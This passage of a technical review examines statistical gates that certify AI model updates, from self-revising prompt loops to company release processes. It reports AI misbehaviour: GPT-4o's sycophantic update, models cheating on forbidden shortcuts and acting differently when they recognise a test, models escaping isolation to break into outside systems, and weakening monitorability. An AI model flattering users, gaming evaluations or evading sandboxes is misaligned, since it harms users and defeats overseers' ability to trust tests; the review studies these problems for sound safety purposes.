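Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected success. Nobody can supply such proofs for systems that learn from noisy data. The Statistical Gödel Machine, introduced in *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), replaces the proof with a statistical certificate. It compares the candidate with the current version in paired runs that use the same tasks or random seeds. It accepts the candidate if a lower confidence bound on the gain is above zero or if a betting test reaches its threshold.

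Every accepted revision becomes the starting point for later ones, so Wu and colleagues set a single error budget for the whole run, which limits the chance of ever accepting a revision that brings no gain. In the September 2026 version of the paper, the simulations give the k-th confirmation test a share of α/(k(k + 1)), one of the schedules described earlier for a series with no planned end. Each candidate first goes through a screening that takes little compute. Failing the screening uses none of the budget, but a failed confirmation test uses up its share.

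An experiment in the 2025 version shows why confirmation is necessary. It used ImageNet-100, a task in which a model sorts photographs into 100 classes. A change to the training recipe appeared to raise accuracy by 2.9 points in four short runs, but it lowered accuracy by 4.0 points in 12 longer runs, and the gate rejected it.

The revised version adds a demonstration on ImageNet-100 in which the system actually adopts an update. The researchers limited it in advance to two attempts. At each attempt, the program freezes the two models, draws images at random with replacement from a fixed pool, and applies an exact test to the images that only one model classifies correctly. Each test is valid even if the candidate depends on earlier results from the same pool, because each attempt makes a new random draw. But the certificate covers only the gain on that pool. A system that learned the pool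 through repeated feedback could pass without classifying other photographs any better. Two attempts are also little evidence of how the gate behaves over a long run, and Wu and colleagues make no claim about that.

The 2025 version reported several certified gains that the revised version no longer counts as certified. On CIFAR-10, another image set, 25 and 30 pairs of training runs had shown an average gain of about 2.3 points. The revised version lists empirical Bernstein lower bounds of −80 and −66 points for these results. The 2025 algorithm also never reset the betting wealth between candidates, so evidence for a good candidate could help a bad one pass. The revised tests start each candidate with one dollar of wealth.

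Two simulations in the revision compare acceptance rules. In the first, a program repeatedly adjusted how finely it divided the range of a numerical integral. At one accuracy requirement, 76.5% of runs without a confirmation test adopted a harmful change, compared with none of the runs that used the test.

The second simulation shows how many real improvements the gate rejects. Each of 2,000 runs had 40 rounds, and the proposer offered about 18 real improvements per run. Each observation was +1 or −1, and a candidate's gain was the average of its observations. When the larger improvements had a gain of 0.25, the gate accepted about five improvements per run. When they had a gain of 0.10, it accepted 0.32 per run and missed about 98% of the real improvements. A rule that tested every candidate at the full 5% level accepted 1.30 per run.

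In return, the budget cut the share of runs that accepted any revision without a gain from about 4% to 0.15%. Almost all the errors it prevented involved revisions with no effect. Even without the budget, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful revision. In this simulation, a team whose improvements are small would have given up a lot to keep out mostly harmless changes.

The power falls because each new test gets a smaller share of the budget. The table gives the chance that a revision with a gain of 0.10 passes the confirmation test with at most 512 observations. The last column shows the highest chance any test could achieve under the same limits.

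| Confirmation test | Error share | This gate | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would help, but by the 40th confirmation even the best one would nearly always reject this improvement, so the team would have to collect more observations per test. Wu and colleagues also prove that if every test uses a limited number of such observations and the shares add up to a finite budget, the gate will eventually stop accepting anything.

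### TAME and its anchors

A Statistical Gödel Machine certifies a single score, so a revision could still harm one kind of task while the average rises. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, describe a family of acceptance rules that also checks each category of task, or slice. TAME stands for tolerance, anchor, margin and evaluation data. The rule accepts a revision if it meets two conditions:

- average score of the revision − average score of the incumbent ≥ τ
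- score of the revision on category c ≥ anchor for c − η, for every category c

The margin τ is the smallest measured gain in the average that the rule will accept. The tolerance η is the loss it allows on a category, and the anchor is the level from which it measures that loss. Hamm and Zhang compare three anchors:

- **Current version.** The anchor is the incumbent's score, so it falls whenever an accepted revision lowers that score.
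- **Starting version.** The anchor is the score of the first version and never moves.
- **Best level reached.** The anchor rises whenever an accepted version sets a new record on a category, and it never falls.

With the first anchor, losses within the tolerance can add up, as they do when a gate compares each medical update only with its predecessor. Hamm and Zhang give an example with two categories, exact scores and a tolerance of 2 points. The first category starts at 50% and the second at 10%. Six revisions raise the first category to 80%, and each of the next 25 proposals would lower it by 1.9 points and raise the second by 3.5. The table shows the results with each anchor.

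| Anchor | Accepted out of the 25 | First category at the end | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 25 | 32.5% | 65.0% |
| Starting version | 16 | 49.6% | 57.8% |
| Best level reached | 1 | 78.1% | 45.8% |

The best-level anchor preserves performance in the first category but gives up 19 points of average score. That trade may be right if the first category measures how reliably the system refuses dangerous requests, and wrong if the two categories are interchangeable kinds of arithmetic.

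Each estimated score may be off by up to some error ε. Hamm and Zhang prove that, with high probability, no category falls more than η + 2ε below its starting level with the second anchor, or below its best level with the third. One ε allows for the error in the anchor and the other for the error in the revision's score. The limit applies to every version the loop deploys and doesn't grow with the number of accepted revisions. Separately, if τ exceeds the largest likely error in the measured gain, every accepted revision raises the true average.

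These guarantees require a lot of data. In simulations with six categories and 300 decisions per run, the certified margin was 10 to 20 standard errors of the measured gain. With 100 test items per category, the margin was 19 points, and the gate accepted one revision in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 items per category and moderate conflict between categories, the starting-version anchor achieved 86% of the gain possible with exact scores.

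Most of the excess arises because Hoeffding's inequality is loose. A normal approximation at the same error level would need a margin of about four standard errors. None of the 608,743 revisions accepted with the certified margin lowered the true average. Halving the margin still led to no errors in about 134,000 accepted revisions.

Hamm and Zhang also simulated a practical version with 100 items per category and a margin of one or two standard errors. They counted a category as lost if it ever fell more than 20 points below its starting level. Under strong conflict, where revisions that helped some categories often hurt others, the simple keep-if-better rule lost a category in 40% to 98% of runs, depending on the problem. With a margin of two standard errors, the current-version anchor lost a category in 20% to 58% of runs, and the other two anchors did so in at most 1%. But the average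 gain with the starting-version anchor was 13 to 20 points lower than with keep-if-better, and in one of the three problems the starting-version anchor gained only 2 points.

The next experiment ran the loop with a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which revised its own prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry tasks. Each rule had 15 runs of 50 decisions. The average gate in the table has a margin but no anchor.

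| Rule | Average gain | Runs that lost a category |
|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | 44 points | 7 of 15 |
| Average gate | 40 points | 6 of 15 |
| Current-version anchor | 34 points | 0 of 15 |
| Starting-version anchor | 37 points | 0 of 15 |
| Best-level anchor | 34 points | 0 of 15 |

Without an anchor, 13 of 30 runs lost a category at some point, compared with none of the 30 runs with a starting-version or best-level anchor. In one run, a single revision raised average accuracy from 39% to 61% but lowered geometry accuracy from 29% to 8%. All 13 runs had recovered by the final prompt, so testing only the final version would have missed the losses. But if every accepted version had been deployed, some users would have received a version with a loss.

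The experiment doesn't show that the current-version anchor is safe, because each run accepted only about four revisions, too few for small losses to add up. The researchers also chose high-conflict tasks, and the margins were well below the certified size, so the guarantees don't cover these runs.

### BranchCert

TAME's fully certified version may need thousands of scores for every decision. BranchCert, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, introduced in November 2026, is designed to reduce that cost. It applies to loops that propose several revisions in each round and score them on a fixed set of tasks. All the scores form a table, with one row per version and one column per task. The gate pays for the scores one at a time until it can give one of three verdicts:

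- **Accept.** A named candidate meets the requirements, such as a gain of at least 2 points on one group of tasks and a loss of at most 2 points on another.
- **None better.** No candidate in the round meets them.
- **Undecided.** The evaluation budget ran out first, so the incumbent stays.

At the start of each round, the gate draws a random task order that every candidate follows. The tasks a candidate has completed are therefore always a random sample of the full set, so a confidence sequence can bound its total gain over the incumbent before the candidate has completed every task. Because the order is shared, the gate scores the incumbent on each task only once and uses that score in the comparison with every candidate. The order has to be random, since 20.8% of verdicts were wrong when a test on published scores used a fixed order.

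The gate can wrongly accept a candidate or wrongly conclude that none is better, and it limits the probability of each error to α/2. A wrong acceptance requires an error about at least one of the K candidates, so each candidate is allowed an error probability of α/(2K). The rule for concluding "none better" can be less strict, because if a good candidate exists, the conclusion is wrong only when the gate excludes that particular candidate. The gate therefore divides α/2 only by the number of task groups, not by K.

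A second form of BranchCert also uses scores from earlier rounds. Before drawing the order, it predicts the difference between each candidate and the incumbent on every task. If the incumbent failed a task that six of eight earlier versions solved, the predicted difference is about +0.75. The gate can compute the sum of its predictions without running any candidate, so it only has to estimate how far the true differences deviate from them. If the predictions are good, the deviations vary less than the differences do, and the gate can decide sooner. Bad predictions don't weaken the guarantee, because the gate sets them before it draws the order. When the researchers used the true differences with their signs reversed as predictions, the gate needed only 5.8% more scores than with no predictions.

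Wang and colleagues recorded six loops in which Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own prompt over eight rounds. Each round tested eight candidates and the incumbent on 1,500 mathematics tasks and 1,500 general-knowledge tasks, giving 27,000 scores per round. They replayed every round in eight random orders. On average, the gate needed 19.4% of the scores with predictions and 23.2% without them. A gate that assumed only the best and worst possible value for each missing score needed 39.9%. Most of the saving thus came from the random order and the confidence sequences, and the predictions added a little. On a public table of scores for 95 models, the predictions hardly helped (37.8% with them, 38.2% without).

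None of the 384 replays produced a wrong verdict, but 41 of the 48 rounds ended in "none better". The results therefore mostly show that BranchCert can reject a whole batch efficiently.

Many loops used in practice test revisions on far fewer tasks. GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts, first compares each revised prompt with the one it came from on a small batch of tasks. When Wang and colleagues used this check as a gate, with three tasks from each group, it accepted a candidate that didn't meet the requirements in 57.8% of replays. With ten tasks from each group, the rate rose to 78.6%, probably because ties, which block acceptance, became rarer.

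In another comparison, several gates had the same evaluation budget, and each ran its own loop three times. The budget allowed 12 rounds for BranchCert and four for a gate that scored every candidate on every task. On new mathematics tasks, BranchCert's final prompts reached 92.4% and the other gate's reached 86.5%. With only three runs, that difference barely exceeded twice its standard error. A version of GEPA's check that scored every surviving candidate in full reached 88.0%, which was not clearly different from BranchCert's result.

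### What each guarantee covers

| Gate | Error it limits | Tasks it covers | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Accepting a revision that isn't better | New tasks of the same kind | One decision |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Accepting any revision that isn't better | New tasks of the same kind, or a fixed pool | Whole run |
| TAME with a fixed or best-level anchor | A fall in the average, or a large loss in any category | New tasks in each category | Whole run |
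| BranchCert | A wrong "accept" or "none better" | The recorded score table | One round, or a series with an error budget |

PACE's guarantee assumes fresh tasks for each candidate, whereas the experiments used the same 40 problems throughout.

BranchCert's guarantee permits reuse of the same tasks because it covers only the score table, not the gain on new tasks. To measure that gain, Wang and colleagues tested the first and last prompts of each loop on 500 fresh mathematics tasks. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.9 points, with nearly half of the total gain coming from one loop. The score table also records only one run of each version. When they generated the answers again, about 6% of the scores changed, even though they had set the model to avoid random choices.

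A guarantee for new tasks requires either fresh test items for each decision or a hidden set that reveals only whether a revision passed. Hamm and Zhang calculate that a hidden set needs about 5,950 items per category to keep every estimate within 5 points with 95% confidence, given six categories, 50 decisions and at most five acceptances. Using fresh items for every decision would require about 101,000 per category. As in ease.ml/ci, the reused set must be larger to offset the information its verdicts leak, but here only acceptances increase the required size.

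The gate in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) requires a lower bound on the gain and an upper bound on the regression. According to Hamm and Zhang, it limits only the average regression relative to the current agent, so it doesn't protect each category over a whole run. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) tests each change to a coding agent with an anytime-valid gate that has a fixed error budget. With one model, the full system solved four more of 52 software problems than a control version did, and with another model it solved five more. By the exact test at the 5% level, a lead of four would not be significant, and a lead of five would be significant only if the system solved every problem that the control did.

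A gate doesn't protect behavior that its tasks don't measure. If a system has two safeguards against the same failure, a revision that removes one of them may leave every score unchanged. Hamm and Zhang note that none of the rules in TAME would reject such a revision. Removing the second safeguard later would lower the scores, but by then the system would already have been running with only one.

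## What do companies check before a release, and where do the checks fail?

Companies with many users usually release an update in stages. They start with an offline evaluation, which runs the new version on stored examples. They then run a canary test, in which the new version handles a small share of live traffic while engineers watch for crashes, errors and delays. Next, a controlled experiment, or A/B test, assigns users at random to the new version or the current one and compares the results. If the new version does well, the company releases it to everyone and keeps the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

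### Where a confidence bound decides

In 2017, Google's TFX platform for training and serving models checked new models offline. It compared a new model's measured quality with a fixed threshold and with a baseline, such as the model then in service, and held back any model that failed either comparison. This rule compares only point estimates unless the team adds an allowance for chance.

Netflix engineers published a sequential method for canary tests in 2022. It compares the new software with the old as data arrive and raises an alarm as soon as it finds a regression. A harmless update has at most an α chance of ever triggering an alarm. This no-detected-harm rule remains valid under continuous checking, so it suits canary tests, which are meant to catch large faults quickly while few users are exposed to them.

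In the controlled experiment, the release decision can be based on a lower bound, as it is for every protected metric under Spotify's 2024 rule. Of these three older accounts, only Spotify's requires ruling out harm beyond a set margin before release.

The IT consulting firm's gate for document-answering systems has lenient cut-offs, so it behaves much like a point-estimate rule. Two other offline gates from 2026 differ sharply in how they treat uncertainty.

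### A tolerance without a bound

*OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) describes a system at Harvard that recommends which processors and settings to use for running a language model on a shared cluster. A prediction model estimates how much text per second each setup will produce, and the system periodically retrains it on new measurements. The new version replaces the old one if its average prediction error is no more than 0.5 percentage points higher and it has at least as much training data. Balamurugan and Bush cite TFX as a precedent for this gate.

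In the one reported update, the dataset grew from 447 to 460 benchmark runs and the error rose from 5.89% to 6.19%. The increase of 0.30 percentage points was within the allowance, so the system promoted the new model.

The gate does not account for chance. A lower-bound rule with the same tolerance would have required 0.30 + 1.645σ to be at most 0.5, which means a standard error σ of at most about 0.12 points. If each of the roughly 65 workloads in the runs counts as one independent item, the difference between the two models' errors could have a standard deviation of only about one point across workloads. That is possible for two models trained on nearly the same data, but the gate does not check it.

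The increase may not be a regression, because the two percentages seem to come from different sets of runs. If the error on the original 447 runs had stayed the same, an average error of about 16.5% on the 13 new ones would explain the whole increase. The update extended the model to longer texts and more simultaneous requests, where its earlier predictions had been wrong by 24% to 32%. The new model could therefore be better on every kind of request and still have a higher average error. Scoring both versions on the same runs would show whether the new one is worse and give the team the paired differences it needs for a bound.

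Prediction error is also only a proxy for how good the recommendations are. In one case, the system recommended the wrong numerical precision for a large model that filled the processor's memory. Balamurugan and Bush fixed this by adding a penalty for nearly full memory to the formula that ranks the options. The recommendations improved, but the prediction model stayed the same, so a gate based on its error would have shown no improvement.

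### A bound on a system that includes human review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases an offline gate on a lower confidence bound. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) evaluates an AI agent together with a rule for when a person reviews its work. In the main example, an agent reads a patient's record and answers an audit question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a confidence level with each answer. Answers above a threshold go through automatically, and a clinician reviews the rest.

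The reliability of the whole system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers that go through without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Suppose 70% of answers go through, 80% of them are right, and reviewers get 90% of the other cases right. Then R is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 83%.

READY uses one set of cases to find the cheapest review rule that reaches a target reliability, then freezes the rule and tests it on separate cases. The system qualifies only if the lower bound on its reliability is at or above the target. If the system in the example got 332 of 400 test cases right, the exact 95% lower bound would be just under 80%, so it would qualify for a 79% target but not an 80% one. If the system fails, the team may not adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases.

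Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 agent systems and 750 cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was probably the better guide to which of its answers were wrong. A comparison of accuracy alone would have missed that GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review.

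Whether a system qualifies depends on an assumption about the reviewers. When nobody has reviewed the cases, the evaluator has to assume a value for h, and the bound doesn't cover error in that value. READY can therefore report the lowest h at which the system would still qualify, so the organization can check whether the actual h is at least that high.

Unlike a release gate, READY compares a system with a fixed target rather than with the current one, so an organization whose current system is 85% reliable could replace it with one that qualifies at 76%. Each qualification also covers only one system and one target. A company that tested all 16 systems and chose the cheapest one that qualified would need to correct for testing many candidates.

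### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can go through every stage and still release a worse model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

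OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a training reward for responses like those users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

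The candidate then went through four kinds of checks:

- **Offline evaluations** of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behavior.
- **Expert testing**, in which experienced staff talked to the model at length. Some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
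- **Safety evaluations**, which could block a release but focused mostly on harm by malicious users.
- **An A/B test** with a small number of users. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. But none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some testers were uneasy about the update despite its good numbers. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

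The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Keeping that version available limited the damage to a few days.

### What a bound would have certified

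OpenAI doesn't say whether it computed confidence bounds for the A/B test, but a strict bound would probably not have prevented the release. A bound allows for chance in the measurements, and the trouble here lay in what they measured. Write the gain on the measured metric as

measured gain = gain in real quality + b

where b is the amount by which the metric flatters the candidate. More data brings the lower bound closer to the measured gain, but it leaves b unchanged.

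Suppose 60% of ratings are positive for the incumbent and 62% for the candidate, with 20,000 ratings for each. The lower bound on the gain is about 1.2 points, so the gate releases the candidate. If the candidate's advice is three points worse for users, the ratings overstate its gain by five points (b = 5). Collecting ten times as many ratings would make the gate even more likely to release it.

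A large b is more likely when training rewards the same signal that the experiment later measures. The April update was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted the same kind of ratings. The test used new conversations, which rules out luck with particular examples, but a model that has learned to get approval by agreeing with people will also get it from new users.

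OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and decided that problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality could block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or expert judgment, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers and promised to publish known limitations with each update.

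The sycophancy evaluation is easy to add to a gate as another protected metric with its own non-inferiority margin. It covers a failure that OpenAI now knows about, but the next one may be different. Expert judgment can cover a wider range of failures, though its error rates are unknown. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so one case where they were right doesn't show how much weight their doubts deserve. A practical compromise is to delay the release when testers have doubts, until someone has turned those doubts into a test.

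### What AI laboratories publish about release decisions

By late 2026, OpenAI was publishing much more about its reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The table is based on a detailed news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
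|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Ordinary work by staff, outside the isolated systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and by organizations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Before staff can use the model, OpenAI tests whether it evades safety restrictions and replays records of past programming work to see how the model behaves. Before the public can use it, OpenAI runs more evaluations, attacks the model with automated tools and reviews the warnings that monitoring raised during internal use. Outside organizations also test the most capable models. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

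These reviews start long before release because testing can now do harm. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 20, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a badly configured network service. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. A gate designed on the assumption that a candidate is harmless until release suits a spam filter tested offline, but it doesn't suit agents like these.

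The decision to release a model rests on judgment about the remaining risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews separate reports on the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Fixed thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. With suitable tools, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

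When a company checks a model before release, a gain over the previous model can count against releasing it. A higher score on breaking into computers means the model is more dangerous, whereas a higher score would favor releasing a spam filter. The pessimistic estimate is therefore an upper bound on the capability or the failure rate.

It is difficult to run enough tests to show that severe failures are rare enough for a product with hundreds of millions of users. If testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no severe failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If 500 million users each had one conversation a week, a rate of 0.1% would mean 500,000 severe failures a week. A company therefore has to cite its safeguards as well as its test results when it argues that a model is safe to release.

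A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use, and aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also argues through numbered claims, for example that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Its evidence for this claim includes experience with earlier models and an alignment assessment. Such claims are expert judgments, and nobody can check them against a long-run error rate, as they could check a statistical gate's error limit α.

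No leading laboratory appears to have published a release decision based on a statistically certified improvement over its previous model. This may matter little for overall capability, since the gains between major models are often large. It matters more for small, frequent updates, such as the one in April 2025, and for claims that a new model is safer than the last.

### When the model recognizes the test

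Every gate assumes that a candidate behaves in tests as it will in use. A language model may break this assumption by recognizing a test and acting differently. Let a model's shift be its score in tests minus its score in comparable real use. Then

gain in tests = gain in use + (candidate's shift − incumbent's shift)

If being tested shifts both models' behavior by the same amount, the shifts cancel in the comparison. The gate goes wrong when the candidate is better than the incumbent at recognizing tests, or reacts to them more strongly. More test data doesn't fix this, just as it doesn't fix a poor metric.

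An experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. The experiment gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated.

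| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Improvement | 23 points | 46 points |

The line doubled the newer model's apparent improvement. Even the smaller figure may be too high, since a model can suspect a test without being told. The result comes from one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a comparison on other tasks also suggests that artificial tests can overstate improvement. On a wider set of artificial tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, about 30%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, and peralice's impression was that the two models exploit weak grading about equally often. A gate using only the artificial tasks could certify a large gain in honesty that hardly exists on other tasks.

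Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The models, acting as agents, had to handle warnings, restrictions or obstacles safely. All six did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was about. If a candidate misreads tests more often than the incumbent does, the tests will understate its safety relative to the incumbent's, and the gate may delay a real improvement.

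Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference to its scores. Telling it what the test measured moved the scores substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. This seems to conflict with the Fable 5.2 result, but the line in that experiment also hinted at the benchmark's purpose by revealing that it measured behavior. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

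A release team therefore needs to know how much recognizing a test changes a model's score, not just how often it happens. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the report Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no estimate of whether test awareness made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Internal signals suggested that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Without an estimate of the effect, nobody can correct for it when comparing Mythos 5.2 with its predecessors.

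One remedy is to track the gap between tests and real use, as OpenAI has started to do. Another is to rely more on evidence from real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal use and simulated deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. A gate could take its certification set from records of real work, provided the candidate can't tell a replayed task from a live one.

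One AI model now commonly monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning, which works only if the reasoning reveals what the monitored model is doing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A laboratory that turns to monitoring because it distrusts its tests may therefore find that monitoring also becomes less reliable with each new model.

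## What does caution cost, and how strict should the gate be?

A stricter gate prevents more bad releases, but it also rejects or delays more good candidates. On the simulated driving task, High Confidence Policy Improvement with its strictest bound needed up to 900 trajectories before it changed the policy. BRIDGE cut false improvements from 19% of accepted updates to 1%, but it also lost more than half of the worthwhile updates. In some of the TAME simulations, fixed anchors reduced the average gain by 13 to 20 points.

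### How long certification takes

The estimated gain must exceed z_α standard errors to pass the gate. For the candidate to pass with probability 1 − β, its true gain D must be another z_β standard errors higher. With n paired items, the standard error is σ/√n, where σ is now the standard deviation of a single paired difference. Solving for n gives

n = (z_α + z_β)² σ² / D²

For 80% power, z_β is 0.84. The table shows how many items a gate needs when the two models disagree on 10% of them, and how many days it takes to label those items at 200 a day.

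| True gain | α = 0.05 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,540 items, 8 days | 3,850 items, 19 days |
| 1 point | 6,180 items, 31 days | 15,440 items, 77 days |
| 0.5 points | 24,700 items, 124 days | 61,800 items, 309 days |

Reducing α by a factor of 50 multiplies the wait by 2.5, while halving the gain multiplies it by four. A company that retrains its spam filter every month would have a newer candidate ready before it could certify a one-point gain. If the company receives 100,000 messages a day, the incumbent misclassifies about 31,000 more messages during the 31-day wait than the better filter would. At α = 0.001, that number rises to about 77,000.

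If the company labels only the messages on which the filters disagree, certifying the one-point gain takes about 620 labels, or three days, at α = 0.05. Even at α = 0.001 it takes only about eight days. Labelling only these messages can therefore save more time than loosening the error limit, if there are enough unlabelled messages.

### How many releases are false?

In the earlier example with ten real improvements among 100 candidates, nearly half of the releases had no gain, even though the gate had 50% power. With 30% power, only three improvements pass alongside an average of 4.5 candidates with no gain, so 60% of releases are false. In general, if a share q of candidates are better and the rest have no gain, the false share is

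(1 − q)α / ((1 − q)α + q × power)

Tightening the gate on the same data has limited benefit because it also lowers power. At α = 0.01, 44% of releases are still false, and power drops to 11%, so the gate passes about one in ten real improvements instead of three. With roughly five times as much data at α = 0.05, power rises to 80% and the share of false releases falls to 36%. Better candidates would help most. If half of them were improvements, only 14% of releases would be false, even at 30% power.

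These false releases do no direct damage because the candidates are no worse than the incumbent. The team also needs to know how large the losses and gains are to decide how strict the gate should be.

### What a strict gate gives up

Suppose the true gains of a team's candidates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 point. Half of the candidates are therefore harmful. The test measures each gain with a standard error of 1 point, and the gate releases a candidate if its estimate exceeds a threshold t. The average yield per candidate, counting a refusal as zero, is

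φ(t/√2) / √2

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, also derive a closed-form value for experiments with normally distributed gains.

| Threshold t | α | Candidates released | Harmful share of releases | Average yield | Yield if a lost point counts 3.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
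| 0.7 | 24% | 31% | 16% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 12% | 6% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A team that could see the true gains would earn 0.40 points per candidate. Releasing whenever the estimate is positive earns 0.28, and the 5% gate earns half as much as that rule. The gate does better only if a point lost counts more than about 3.5 times as much as a point gained. At that weight, a threshold of 0.7 beats both. The 5% gate's threshold of 1.645 would be the best choice only if a lost point counted about 20 times as much as a gained one.

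More data narrows the gap. With four times as many items, the standard error is half a point, and the simple rule gains 0.36 points while the 5% gate gains 0.27. The share of releases that are harmful falls to 15% under the simple rule and 2% under the gate.

The result also depends on the average candidate being as good as the incumbent. If most candidates are worse, a positive estimate is more likely to be luck and the threshold should be higher. When the standard error equals the spread of true gains, as it does here, the α that maximizes the average yield equals the share of candidates that are better than the incumbent. A 5% gate would then be right for a team if one in twenty of its candidates were an improvement. In Hu and Tang's experiments with self-revising prompts, 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements, so the best α could vary widely between systems.

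### The case against a fixed error level

Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, argue that significance tests are a poor way to make marketing decisions. If two versions are equally good and deployment is free, a company loses nothing by wrongly concluding that one is better. Yet the usual test is designed mainly to avoid this error, and it doesn't account for the number of users. A company that tests two web pages loses clicks on every visitor who sees the worse page, and a longer test leaves fewer visitors to benefit from the result.

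They choose the test size that maximizes total profit from the test and everything after it. The best size per version is slightly less than

s√N / (2τ)

where N is the total number of users, s is the standard deviation of a single user's outcome and τ is the spread of true averages among versions. The test grows only with the square root of the audience. The conventional formula takes no account of the audience and grows with s².

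In the main example, 100,000 people will visit a website. Data from 2,101 earlier tests suggest that click rates average 68% and vary by about 3 percentage points between page versions. The profit-maximizing test shows each page to 2,284 visitors, then shows the winner to everyone else. A conventional test, designed to detect a difference of 1.36 percentage points, needs 18,468 visitors per page. The smaller test picks the worse page more often (10% of the time versus 3.6%) but yields 476 more clicks in total. For an advertising campaign aimed at a million people, the conventional test would need 4.8 million people in each group.

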